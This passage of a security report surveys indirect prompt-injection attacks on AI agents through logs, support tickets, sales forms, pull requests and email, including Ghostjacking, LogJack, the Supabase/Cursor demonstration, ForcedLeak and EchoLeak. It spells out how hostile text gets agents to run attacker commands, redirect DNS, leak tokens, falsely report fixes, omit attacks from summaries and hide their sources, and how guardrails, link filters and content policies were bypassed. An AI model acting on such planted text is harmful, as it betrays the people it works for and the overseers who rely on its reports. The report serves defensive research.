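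According to the official advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), the risk likewise depends on a model reading the log later. In *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk*, Underhill (2026) quotes the maintainers as saying that "impact is limited" for owners who never give their logs to a model or other automation. The maintainers released a corrected version in February 2026.

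Snyk's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs Affecting openclaw package* (2026) classifies the flaw as CWE-117, the long-standing category for software that writes outsiders' text to a log without cleaning it. A tool that scans code for CWE-117 could find the line responsible, but it couldn't detect whether anyone had asked an agent to read the log, which in this case determines whether the flaw matters. Eye Security suggests limiting the length of each header, among other repairs. This would leave an attacker less space for a convincing story, though a harmful request may need only a sentence.

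### Ghostjacking

Tenet Security, the company behind Agentjacking, presented three more attacks at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas on August 9, 2026. It calls them Ghostjacking. The first uses Cloudflare's firewall, and SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives the fullest account of it:

1. The attacker sends a website a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block. The user agent contains text that looks like a security scanner's report of a problem with the company's DNS records, the public entries that direct web visitors and email to the right servers.
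2. Cloudflare blocks the request and logs the user agent word for word.
3. An analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent reads the log through an MCP connection.
4. The agent takes the text for a real finding and "repairs" the DNS records through a second MCP connection, which can change the company's Cloudflare settings. The new records direct the company's visitors and email to the attacker.

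The agent then reports the problem as resolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The firewall has worked throughout, but it no longer protects much because visitors now go elsewhere. An attacker who receives a company's email can also ask other services to reset its staff's passwords.

Tenet demonstrated this attack with Cursor and also tried it on Claude Code. Claude Code obeyed "9 times out of 10", the company says in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

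The second attack uses Datadog, a software monitoring service. Datadog has a public key for web pages, much like Sentry's DSN, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys online. An attacker can use one to plant an urgent alert that recommends a command. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the command, which downloaded the attacker's package and sent out passwords and cloud credentials. The attack works the same way as Agentjacking, which suggests that Sentry was not unusual.

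The third attack again uses Sentry but adds a second agent, Seer, which is Sentry's own agent for analysing errors. When a coding agent such as Cursor queries Sentry about an error, Seer reads the fake report and includes the attacker's fix in its analysis as its own finding. The coding agent trusts Seer and runs the fix.

Seer makes the problem harder to fix. Labeling strangers' text is not enough, because Seer's advice comes from Sentry's own software. A label that named only Seer as the author would be correct but misleading, so it would also have to record whose text Seer had read.

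#### How many companies are exposed

Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, or just over 1% of the Fortune 500. The true number may well be higher, since outsiders can't see most of the connections that companies give their agents, but there is no evidence that it is anywhere near the half that Infosecurity Magazine claims. The magazine's claim appears to rest on the share of Fortune 500 companies that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). But a company that uses Cloudflare is exposed only if it has an agent that reads the firewall's log and can also change DNS records.

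Tenet told all three vendors about the problem in June. It says they fixed what they could before the talk, and that the platforms acknowledge they can't close the underlying gap themselves. This is largely true of Cloudflare, because its analysts need the user-agent string and its customers decide whether the AI agent that reads the log may also change their settings. Brown and his colleagues at IANS advise customers to keep such agents read-only.

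Brown also warns of "attribution collapse". An agent often works under an employee's login, so the record of changes may show that employee as the person who redirected the company's email. A bank or hospital then has to explain to its regulator who made the change, and may lack the evidence to do so. The log normally used to establish this also contains the attacker's instructions, but only as one blocked request among thousands.

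### LogJack

Tenet chose its targets and wording to show that an attack was possible. Shah (2026) set out in *LogJack* to measure how often models obey text in a log. Shah works for Amazon but did the research independently.

The study used 42 texts in five kinds of records on Amazon's cloud, including application logs, error reports and software build output. Ten were harmless, and the other 32 contained a command that would help an attacker, for example by giving an account more permissions, copying data or running a program from the internet. Some used obvious phrases such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", while others imitated the repair instructions that companies write for their own engineers. An attacker could get such text into a log by typing it into an application and causing an error, because error messages often repeat what the user entered.

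Shah gave eight models three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command so that none ran, and it ended the session at the first dangerous one. Each model saw each text five times, for a total of 160 trials per model with hostile texts and 50 with harmless ones. In the main condition, Shah told the models in the prompt that they could investigate and fix problems. In another condition, Shah added an instruction to the same prompt to report findings and not execute any fixes.

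| Model | Ran the attacker's exact command | Same, when told not to execute fixes | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
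| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

With the one-sentence instruction not to execute fixes, seven of the eight models ran the attacker's command in fewer than 2% of trials, although Llama still ran it in almost a third. The instruction also stopped every dangerous command on harmless logs. However, the agent no longer fixes anything, and a company that wants this result can get it more reliably by removing the tools that make changes.

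The models also ran dangerous commands after reading harmless logs, some of which described incidents that staff had already resolved and the steps they took. Llama did so in 44% of these trials. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%, slightly more often than it did with the hostile logs, so the attacks can't explain all of its risky behaviour. Even without an attack, an agent could cause an outage by repeating last month's repair on a system that has since changed.

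Models could also recognise an attack and still respond dangerously. Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 72% of trials but ran a dangerous command in 19%. These commands were its own attempts to investigate or repair the supposed problem. It ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the attacker's text probably prompted them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a command suspicious and removed the web address that the command would have sent data to. It then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system if the test software had let it through.

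The disguise made a large difference. GPT-4o did not follow a text with an obvious override in any of five trials, but it followed one that cited a made-up company procedure in all five. Devstral's stated reason for running an attacker's command was that "the resolution is documented in the logs", which would often be a good reason for an engineer to run a command.

#### Why the filters missed it

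Shah also ran the texts through guardrails, which are filters that cloud companies sell to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's filter found one of the 32 hostile texts, the one with the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Google's found none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI found one and also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's didn't inspect the results of tool calls, so it couldn't detect any of them.

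All the filters recognised the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log entry. Shah attributes the difference to the filters' training on blunt attacks and to the timestamps, service names and error codes, which make a text look like normal technical material. The filters that checked the agent's commands did somewhat better than those that checked the incoming logs, because a dangerous command has recognisable parts whatever the wording of the log.

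Shah reported the problem to Google, which replied that bypasses of its safety guardrails are "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". A customer who buys such a filter to protect an agent that reads logs might reasonably have expected Google to treat bypasses as in scope.

### Why Sonnet 4.6 resisted LogJack but not Ghostjacking

Ghostjacking succeeded nine times in ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media. In LogJack, the same model never ran an attacker's exact command in 160 trials.

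The most likely reason is the wording. Shah wrote the 32 hostile texts in advance and gave the same ones to every model, without revising those that failed. Tenet could adapt its text to the target. SecurityWeek describes a laboratory test in which one AI session attacked another, and neither had any memory of the other. Each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, and the target eventually ran the attack. A test with fixed texts can't measure resistance to an attacker who learns from each failure. But neither SecurityWeek nor SC Media makes clear whether Tenet used this method to write the Cloudflare text, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

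The requested actions also differed. Changing a DNS record with Cloudflare's own tool looks like routine administration, while some of LogJack's commands gave an account more powers, copied data or ran outside code, actions a careful model may have learned to avoid. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.6 never ran the npm package in LogJack's attack but did run one in Tenet's Datadog demonstration.

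Another possible cause is the software around the model. Shah used a prompt of a few sentences and five simple tools. Claude Code has its own instructions and permission settings, and Tenet connected it to real services through MCP. Any of these could make a model either more likely or less likely to act on a log.

The two tests also counted different things. LogJack's 0% is the share of trials in which the first dangerous command matched the attacker's text exactly. If the model had done what the attacker wanted with a differently worded command, Shah would have counted that only under "any dangerous command", where Sonnet 4.6 scored 19.4%. In the Cloudflare attack, success meant that the agent changed the DNS records, in whatever wording. A looser measure might therefore have raised Sonnet's LogJack score, but it would still have been far below 90%.

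Both figures are less precise than they look. Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.3% for Sonnet's result, but that interval treats all 160 trials as independent. The trials were five attempts at each of 32 texts, and a model that resists a text once will usually resist it again. If all five attempts at a text always had the same outcome, the upper limit would be about 11%. Tenet's "9 times out of 10" may mean exactly ten runs, in which case the true rate could be as low as 55%. The company also had good reason to present the attack that worked best.

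Someone could separate these explanations by running Tenet's text in Shah's test software and Shah's texts in Claude Code. Without that test, the 0% result shows only that Sonnet 4.6 resisted 32 particular texts, and the nine-in-ten result shows only that it failed against one well-prepared attack. A company deciding whether to let an agent change its DNS records should give more weight to the second result, because real attackers can also prepare.

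### Summaries that leave out the attack

An agent that can't change anything can still mislead the analyst who reads its summary. Pandey and Bhujang tested this in May 2026 with gpt-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, and gave it no tools. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each condition. Of these, 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection or repeated login attempts, and all 120 also contained text meant to fool the model. The model had to label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

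The study compared four kinds of injected text. Neither direct orders to ignore previous instructions nor text made to look encoded ever got a malicious entry labelled harmless. But when the text falsely claimed to come from a security administrator who had already approved the entry, the model labelled 68% of the malicious entries harmless. For summaries, the most effective method was to imitate the end of the log and add a fake verdict after it. In 96% of cases, the model accepted the verdict, played down the attack or left it out of the summary.

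The researchers then added defences that a company could build without changing the model:

| Defence | False authority: attacks labelled harmless | Fake verdict: summaries that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Tags around each field, and a warning that the contents are untrusted | 15% | 75% |
| Tags, warning and a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% |
| Tags, warning and a fixed set of permitted answers | 33% | 38% |

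The tags and warning improved labels greatly but summaries much less. Also limiting the model to fixed answers made the labels worse than with the tags and warning alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model still treated the false authority as real, and that having fewer answers to choose from led it to pick "benign" more often. They did not test that explanation, but the result shows that adding a layer of defence does not always help.

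Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. This average makes the defences look better than they are, because half of the texts were of the two kinds that hardly ever worked, and an attacker would use the others.

The failed summaries would also be hard to catch automatically. None of the summaries in the 96% result explicitly labelled the entry benign, so a program that searched for the word "benign" would have missed them. Most omitted the attack or described it too mildly. An analyst who read only the summary would have no reason to open the original entry.

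When the model had to recommend a response and had no defences, false authority led it to advise the analyst to do nothing about a real attack 34% of the time, and the fake verdict did so 39% of the time.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulation of a model from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time against undefended labelling, but the real model resisted them all. Companies that test their log assistant with "ignore previous instructions" may therefore get a reassuring result that is little evidence of how it handles subtler attacks. The percentages apply to one old model and artificial logs, and current models would probably do better.

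Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in July, described in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Their benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contain hostile text. This text is meant to hide an attacker's activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. The attacks succeeded against three commercial models 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%.

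The team also split instructions across several log entries, a technique they call Context Stitching, which worked 76.4% of the time. An attacker can do this by sending several requests, each with a harmless-looking fragment. A filter that checks entries one at a time examines each fragment separately, while the model reads the entries together and can combine them. To catch the attack, a filter would have to examine many entries at once, and a busy website may log thousands of other people's requests between the fragments.

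Karanjai and colleagues then combined a filter on the logs, stricter instructions to the model and a check on its output. This cut successful attacks by 90.4%, though 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

Other tests have found much lower rates to begin with. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 362 successes in 2,250 runs, or 16.1%, when five open models summarised security logs. That figure is an average over nine test conditions, whose rates may differ widely. The gap between 16.1% and 83.4% is too wide to be due to chance and probably reflects different models, texts and definitions of success. A company can't use either number to predict how its own assistant would perform.

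The risk from the remaining 8.4% depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to create a false alarm or set off a harmful command needs only one success among many attempts. Hiding an intrusion is harder, because the intrusion may leave dozens of log entries, and an assistant that judges each one separately would probably flag at least a few. But if the assistant summarizes the whole day at once, one entry with a convincing fake verdict might hide the rest.

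## Support tickets, web forms and work items read with staff privileges

A support queue exists to collect text from outsiders, while a web server's log collects it only as a by-product. Customers describe their problems through a form or an app, and access rules let each customer open only their own tickets. Staff can open every ticket, and often other records such as orders and payments, because they need to see a customer's account to help.

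The access rules determine who can open a record, but not why, so the design relies on staff to use their wide access only deliberately. If a ticket asked a support worker to paste another customer's details into the reply, the worker would refuse, or at least ask a manager. This assumption was never perfectly safe, since fraudsters do talk support staff into granting such requests, but they have to persuade a person, who may get suspicious and warn colleagues. The same assumption applies to sales enquiry forms and to the work items and pull requests (proposed code changes) that programmers review.

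### Row-level security and the key that skips it

Supabase is a company that provides databases for apps. In many of these apps, the customer's browser queries the database almost directly, so the database itself has to stop one customer from reading another's data. It does this through row-level security, a feature of the PostgreSQL database software that Supabase uses. The developer attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies it to each row whenever someone runs a query. If user u runs a query on a table, the result is

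{ r in the table : r matches the query, and rule(u, r) is true }

For a table of tickets, the rule might require the customer number in each row to match the logged-in customer. A customer who asks for all tickets then gets only their own, even if the programmer forgot to filter the results.

Some programs have to ignore these rules. A billing job, for example, needs every customer's rows. Supabase therefore has an account called the service role, for which the database skips the rules. A program logs in to that account with the service-role key, which only software on the company's own servers should have.

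### The Supabase and Cursor demonstration

In July 2025, the security company General Analysis showed how a support ticket could get around row-level security. Its test involved a support app with a Supabase database and a developer who used the coding tool Cursor, connected to that database through MCP. The sequence is close to the four-step ticket example given earlier. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, traces it in detail:

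1. The attacker poses as an ordinary customer and submits a ticket. The message is written for an AI agent. It asks the agent to read a table named integration_tokens and post the contents in the ticket's thread.
2. The app stores the message as data. The support worker who handles the queue has no access to the token table.
3. A developer later asks the assistant in Cursor to show the latest ticket. The assistant fetches it, and the attacker's message enters the context.
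4. The assistant queries the token table. Its MCP server is logged in with the service role, so the database returns the tokens.
5. The assistant adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message, and the attacker reads them there.

Three accounts matter in this story, with very different access:

| Account | Attacker's own ticket | Other customers' tickets | Token table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes | No | No |
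| Support worker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Service role | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Row-level security worked as designed. If the attacker had queried the token table directly, the database would have returned nothing. The restriction on the support worker also worked, so a worker who followed the instructions would have failed at the first step. But neither control stopped the actual query, because it came from an account that was exempt from the rules.

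In the last step, the attacker collected the tokens by opening the ticket that now contained them. Row-level security allowed this because customers can read their own tickets. The attacker therefore needed no outside server or disguised image address to get the tokens out.

The company in this example had also been fairly careful. The staff who read tickets from strangers had limited access, and the developer with the most access had little reason to read them. But one request to the assistant led it to read those tickets with the developer's access.

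Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects to the claim that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, saying that the rules remain fully enforced and that the server was operating at a higher privilege in this case. *Systematization of Knowledge* describes the service-role credentials as bypassing all security policies. The two descriptions are consistent, because the database enforced its rules and the service role is an exception to them. Supabase is right that its database had no bug, but a customer who had set up the rules and then connected an agent this way would still have lost the tokens.

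### How often agents get more access than they need

A developer could avoid this by giving the agent a narrower account. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how often the makers of MCP servers encourage that. Among 10,862 servers in two public collections, they identified 272 that work with SQL databases and obtained the code of 254. For each of the 254, they compared the access specified in the setup instructions with the operations in the code, using three levels: reading data, changing data and administering the database.

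In 207 of the 254 cases (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher level of access than the code appeared to need. Forty-seven explicitly called for root or superuser access or for all privileges, and in 31 of those the code contained only commands for reading data and adding rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account to read three tables of metadata. The published code of 46 servers also contained real passwords or other database credentials.

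The 81.5% figure describes setup instructions, which a careful administrator can ignore. It may also be somewhat too high, because the study could count only operations visible in the code. Some servers accept any query the model writes, so a few of them may have good reason to ask for more access than those operations need. Even so, someone who follows the setup page will usually end up with an agent that can do more than its job requires.

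The database can't distinguish a query prompted by a stranger's ticket from any other, because an MCP server typically logs in once and sends every later query under the same account. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a server that was supposed only to produce reports but had an administrator's credential. Hostile text led it to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command, and the audit log recorded it as an administrative operation by an authorised account.

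Their own tool, MAP, runs outside the MCP server and blocks any operation above the level the company has set for that server. In the Supabase demonstration, a read-only limit would have stopped the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket but not from reading them, because MAP relies on the database's own rules to control which tables the assistant can access.

### How Supabase changed its position

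Supabase's post of September 16, 2025 is unusually frank for a vendor's response. Its author admits to first wanting to dispute the demonstration's setup, which no security team would have approved. But many of Supabase's customers are individuals with no security team, who get an AI to write most of their code and work directly on the production database, which holds real customers' data.

Supabase's post lists its earlier defences under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong". The company had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands in the results, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with models that look for dangerous content. These measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Similar warnings also fell short in Pandey and Bhujang's test on log summaries.

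Supabase first tried to make the model ignore malicious tickets. Its main advice is now "Never connect AI agents directly to production data." It recommends that developers instead use a test database, or a copy with the personal details disguised.

This is good advice for someone building a support app, who can work with invented tickets, but it doesn't help a company that wants an agent to answer its real tickets, because the agent has to read them and look up the customers who wrote them. Supabase suggests the CaMeL design for people who run the whole system themselves. In tests by Choi and colleagues, CaMeL's strict mode stopped every forged-data attack but left most of the agent's normal tasks undone.

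Supabase also recommends that people approve each tool call manually, and warns that they will tire of it. Approval might have protected the tokens, since a developer who had asked to see a ticket could have wondered why the assistant was trying to open a token table. But a developer who had already approved nine requests that morning might equally have approved this one without checking it.

By July 2026, Supabase offered a hosted MCP server, which it had not done at the time of the September post. It now recommends read-only mode as the default, but customers have to add the setting to the server's address themselves. They can also switch off groups of tools they don't need. The post had already conceded that prompt injection remains the biggest concern even in read-only mode, because an agent can still reveal records it can't change.

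### ForcedLeak and the $5 domain

Someone who fills in a sales enquiry form usually has no account or ticket to return to, so an attacker who uses the form needs another way to get the data out. Noma Security, which later reported GrafanaGhost, found one in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. It called the attack ForcedLeak and published it on September 25, 2025.

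The attack used Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which lets a company put a form on its website and saves each response as a lead (a possible customer). *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how Noma built the attack. The researchers first asked Agentforce general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce. It answered them, which suggested that the agent was not confined to its job. They then compared the form's fields and chose Description.

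That field accepts 42,000 characters, or around 7,000 words, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. No customer needs that much room to express interest in a product, but nobody had a strong reason to set a lower limit. A salesperson would have skimmed a rambling enquiry and moved on, whereas an agent reads the full text.

Next, an employee had to ask the agent about the lead, and Noma wrote a question that sounded like a routine request from someone handling enquiries. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that the text in the form mixed harmless instructions with instructions to collect email addresses and send them to a remote server. The agent carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's. The addresses were sent out in a request for an image, as in GrafanaGhost.

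Salesforce's content security policy, a list of the outside sites from which a page may load material, should have blocked an image request to a stranger's server. But the registration of one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5. The policy would then have allowed the page to send data to the new owner. Whoever maintained the list had assumed that each domain would keep its owner. That assumption had become false without anyone changing the list, much as the assumption about who reads the form had.

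Noma reported the problem on July 28, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took back the domain, and on September 8 it began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for anything its agents send out. The Hacker News gives the severity as 9.4 out of 10. That score seems reasonable even though the attack works only when an employee asks about the right lead, because asking about leads is part of employees' jobs and the attacker can submit as many as the form allows.

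The repair restricts where the agent can send data, but a hostile lead can still reach the agent and may still influence what it tells the employee. Salesforce itself describes the list as protection "after a successful prompt injection". Noma also advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious text, since forms submitted before the repair remain in the database. The new protection, like the earlier one, is a list of trusted domains, so it depends on someone checking that the domains still belong to the right people.

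### Text that only the agent can see

An employee who opened the lead in ForcedLeak and read to the end would have found the instructions. Attackers can also hide instructions from employees entirely, because people and agents often read different versions of the same record. Support desks and code reviewers therefore rely on a second assumption, that the screen shows a reviewer everything in the record.

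A July 2026 case involves Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where companies store code and track work items such as bugs and tasks. A programmer who proposes a code change writes a description for reviewers, which can contain an HTML comment, text that browsers don't display. An agent that fetches the description through MCP receives the raw text, including the comment.

On July 21, the security company Manifold published an attack based on this difference (*Invisible Ink*, 2026). A developer asks a coding agent to review a pull request that looks ordinary in the browser but contains a hidden comment telling the agent to fetch information from another project. The agent works with the reviewer's permissions, so it can open projects that the attacker can't. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes the agent reading pages from an internal wiki and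 posting their contents back.

Azure DevOps projects are often private, so the attacker may be someone who already has limited access, such as a contractor on one small project. Even if the company keeps its projects separate, the contractor could use the trick to read the others through any reviewer's agent.

Microsoft already had a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. But Microsoft had applied the marks only in some places, and the attack went through a place without them. Marking all outside text would still have been only a partial defence, and Supabase found the same was true of its warnings.

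Many projects put HTML comments in their bug report templates to explain what to write under each heading, so a comment is not suspicious in itself. HTML comments have been harmless for decades because only people editing the text saw them.

Terminals and approval windows can also hide text from the user. Programmers often use agents in a terminal, a plain text window where special character codes set colours and move the cursor. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) showed that these codes could make text invisible on the screen while the model still received it. The early 2025 version of Claude Code that the company tested did not filter the codes out of tool descriptions or tool results. In a simpler example from Supabase, part of a tool call runs off the edge of the approval window.

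Hidden text therefore weakens human approval as well as human review. A careful person may read everything visible in the pull request and the agent's question, then click "yes" without knowing about the hidden text.

Hidden text is the easier part of the problem to fix. Software can compare the raw text with what the browser displays, or give the agent only the displayed version. The comparison would not catch the long enquiry in ForcedLeak, because anyone who scrolled down could see all of it. Removing hidden text gives reviewers a chance to notice an attack, but only if they read the text, and many people use an agent to avoid reading it.

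Reviewers may also be checking the wrong data store. Cypress tests websites by operating them in a browser and produces a message when a test fails. Most companies would consider these messages internal. *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes an experiment in which a customer's note ended up in such a message and then in the prompt of an agent that sorts test failures. One of the three open models tested acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs, though the restrictions around the agent prevented any damage. A company that had protected only its support queue would have missed this route, because the customer's words had moved to a store that customers can't write to directly.

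### Demonstrations and attacks on real victims

The Supabase case was a test built by General Analysis, although *Systematization of Knowledge* calls it an "incident", which suggests that somebody lost data. In September 2025, Supabase wrote that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. ForcedLeak and the Azure DevOps attack were also researchers' demonstrations. All three prove that the products could fail in this way, but they are little evidence of how often anyone has tried such an attack on a real company.

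Much more work of this kind concerns GitHub, where anyone can open an issue on a public project. In April 2026, VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* described an attack that the researcher Aonan Guan calls Comment and Control. Companies let agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub respond automatically to issues and pull requests in an environment that also holds passwords for building and publishing the software. Guan got the agents to post such secrets in a comment or save them in the code's history, where an outsider could read them. As in the Supabase demonstration, the secrets appeared in the same place where the attacker had written. Microsoft separately found that Anthropic's add-on for GitHub could expose secrets when it processed text from outsiders.

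In the same investigation, published in June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported something closer to a real attack. Someone had been opening issues with instructions in HTML comments, hidden from human readers as in the Azure DevOps case. They did this on a copy of a major open-source documentation project, where an AI bot answered each new issue and could search the code, read files and propose changes. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to find out which texts work "before disclosing or exploiting them". The person may have been a criminal or a researcher hoping for a reward, and a test on a copy has no victim. Still, the case shows that people outside the security companies are refining these texts against working agents.

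A lack of reported victims would be weaker evidence of safety here than for most kinds of attack. A stolen password usually leaves a record of a login from an unusual location, but in the Supabase demonstration, the company's own assistant ran the queries under a valid account, and the attacker only opened a support ticket, as customers do every day. Supabase's statement covers leaks that customers had noticed and reported, and its typical customer has no security team to detect them.

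*Systematization of Knowledge* points out that no normal support task involves the token table, so an agent querying that table while showing a ticket should have raised an alarm. A company can search its past database logs for such queries if the agent has its own account. If the agent shares the service role with the billing job and the nightly backup, its queries will be very hard to pick out.

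## Email archives in which an unread message can act

Anyone who knows or can guess an employee's email address can send them a message of almost any length, whereas a public form limits outsiders to the fields its designer chose. A company that deals with strangers has to allow this. Email security therefore treats a message in the mailbox as harmless until someone opens it, clicks a link, runs an attachment or replies.

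The usual defences work when an employee opens a message or clicks a link, or just before. Filters look for malicious attachments and links before an employee can open them. A banner warns that the sender is outside the company. Some mail systems check a link again when someone clicks it. Staff training teaches people to check where a link leads and to leave suspicious messages alone. An attack failed if nobody opened the message, with exceptions such as flaws in mail programs that let a message run code in the preview pane. Vendors could patch those flaws.

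These defences all fail when an assistant searches the mailbox. A filter is unlikely to flag an email that contains only ordinary sentences. Nobody sees the banner on an unopened message. If an employee leaves the message alone, as trained, it stays in the mailbox, where the assistant can find it, possibly months later.

### How a stranger's email gets next to a confidential file

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, Teams chats, stored files and the company's internal sites, then puts the passages that seem relevant into the model's context along with the question (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone can add text to the material it searches by emailing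 an employee.

Many assistants of this kind search by meaning. The search engine turns the question and each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares their directions:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and p is the embedding of a passage. A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and the engine returns the highest-scoring passages. The formula has no term for who wrote the passage, so a stranger's email about parental leave can score higher than the company's own policy. Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot's search works, and Ravia uses this common method only as an illustration.

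An attacker who sends one short email has to guess what the employee will ask, because the email has only one embedding and few questions will have embeddings close to it. Ravia's solution is "RAG spraying" (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model search results to work from). The attacker sends many emails, or one long email that the search engine splits into pieces, so that at least one email or piece is close to almost any question.

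Ravia's team first considered sending the same instructions many times with small changes, such as a 5 in place of an s. A language model should still understand the altered text, but one of OpenAI's embedding models gave it a similarity to the original of as little as 0.7. The same model rated "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" as more similar to each other than that. The team couldn't tune this trick without knowing which embedding model Copilot used, so it instead wrote one long email that looked like a collection of guides to hiring, leave and other staff matters, and repeated the instructions under each heading. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

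### EchoLeak

Ravia leads the team, then called Aim Labs, that built this email. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the team had a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which finished fixing the flaw in May. It became public on June 11 under the name EchoLeak and the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The attack had to get past a series of controls between the mailbox and the attacker's server.

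The mail filter came first. Reddy and Gujral assume that the message would pass it, since it contained no malware or attachments.

Copilot then had its own classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). The team got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. A stricter classifier would also have blocked legitimate requests, as it would in a support queue.

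Once an employee's question brought the email into the context, Copilot read instructions to pick out the most sensitive information there and add it to the end of a web address. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", because text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Permission checks didn't block it because Copilot was allowed to read both the email and the confidential files, and access rules don't control how the email affects the model's use of those files.

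The next control was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, where a link's address can appear directly after the link's text or further down, like a footnote. The filter recognised only the first form. With a footnote-style link, the team had a complete attack, but the employee still had to click the link.

Replacing the link with an image, the outbound channel that GrafanaGhost later used, removed the click. Copilot's filter missed footnote-style images too.

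The last obstacle was a content security policy, enforced by the browser. As in ForcedLeak, it limited where images could come from, in this case mostly Microsoft's own addresses. The team searched the allowed addresses for a service that would fetch an outside page on request. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, would have worked only if the victim accepted an invitation from the attacker. A service in Teams did not require this. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, passing on the secret in the address.

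Copilot normally lists the documents it used for an answer, and seeing the strange email in that list might have made the employee curious. The email contained an instruction to its "recipient" not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed the instruction. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

#### How serious it was

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both entries list the attack as needing no action by the user, which is what "zero-click" usually means. That slightly overstates the case, because the employee has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the malicious email, though someone who uses Copilot every day easily meets this condition.

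Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production. However, it was a researchers' demonstration, and Microsoft told the team that no customers were affected. Microsoft was in a good position to know, since the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on Ravia's post, the software developer Simon Willison describes the attack as an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. He is right about the outbound channel, but EchoLeak was new in that the victim never had to point the assistant at the hostile text, whereas the user of a web page summariser does.

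Ravia also writes that, as far as the team knows, no setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Ravia's employer sells protection against such attacks and benefits from this claim, but the claim seems true of the attack chain itself. A company could still have reduced the loss, because Microsoft lets administrators label files as sensitive and stop Copilot from summarising them, although this does not protect secrets in unlabelled emails.

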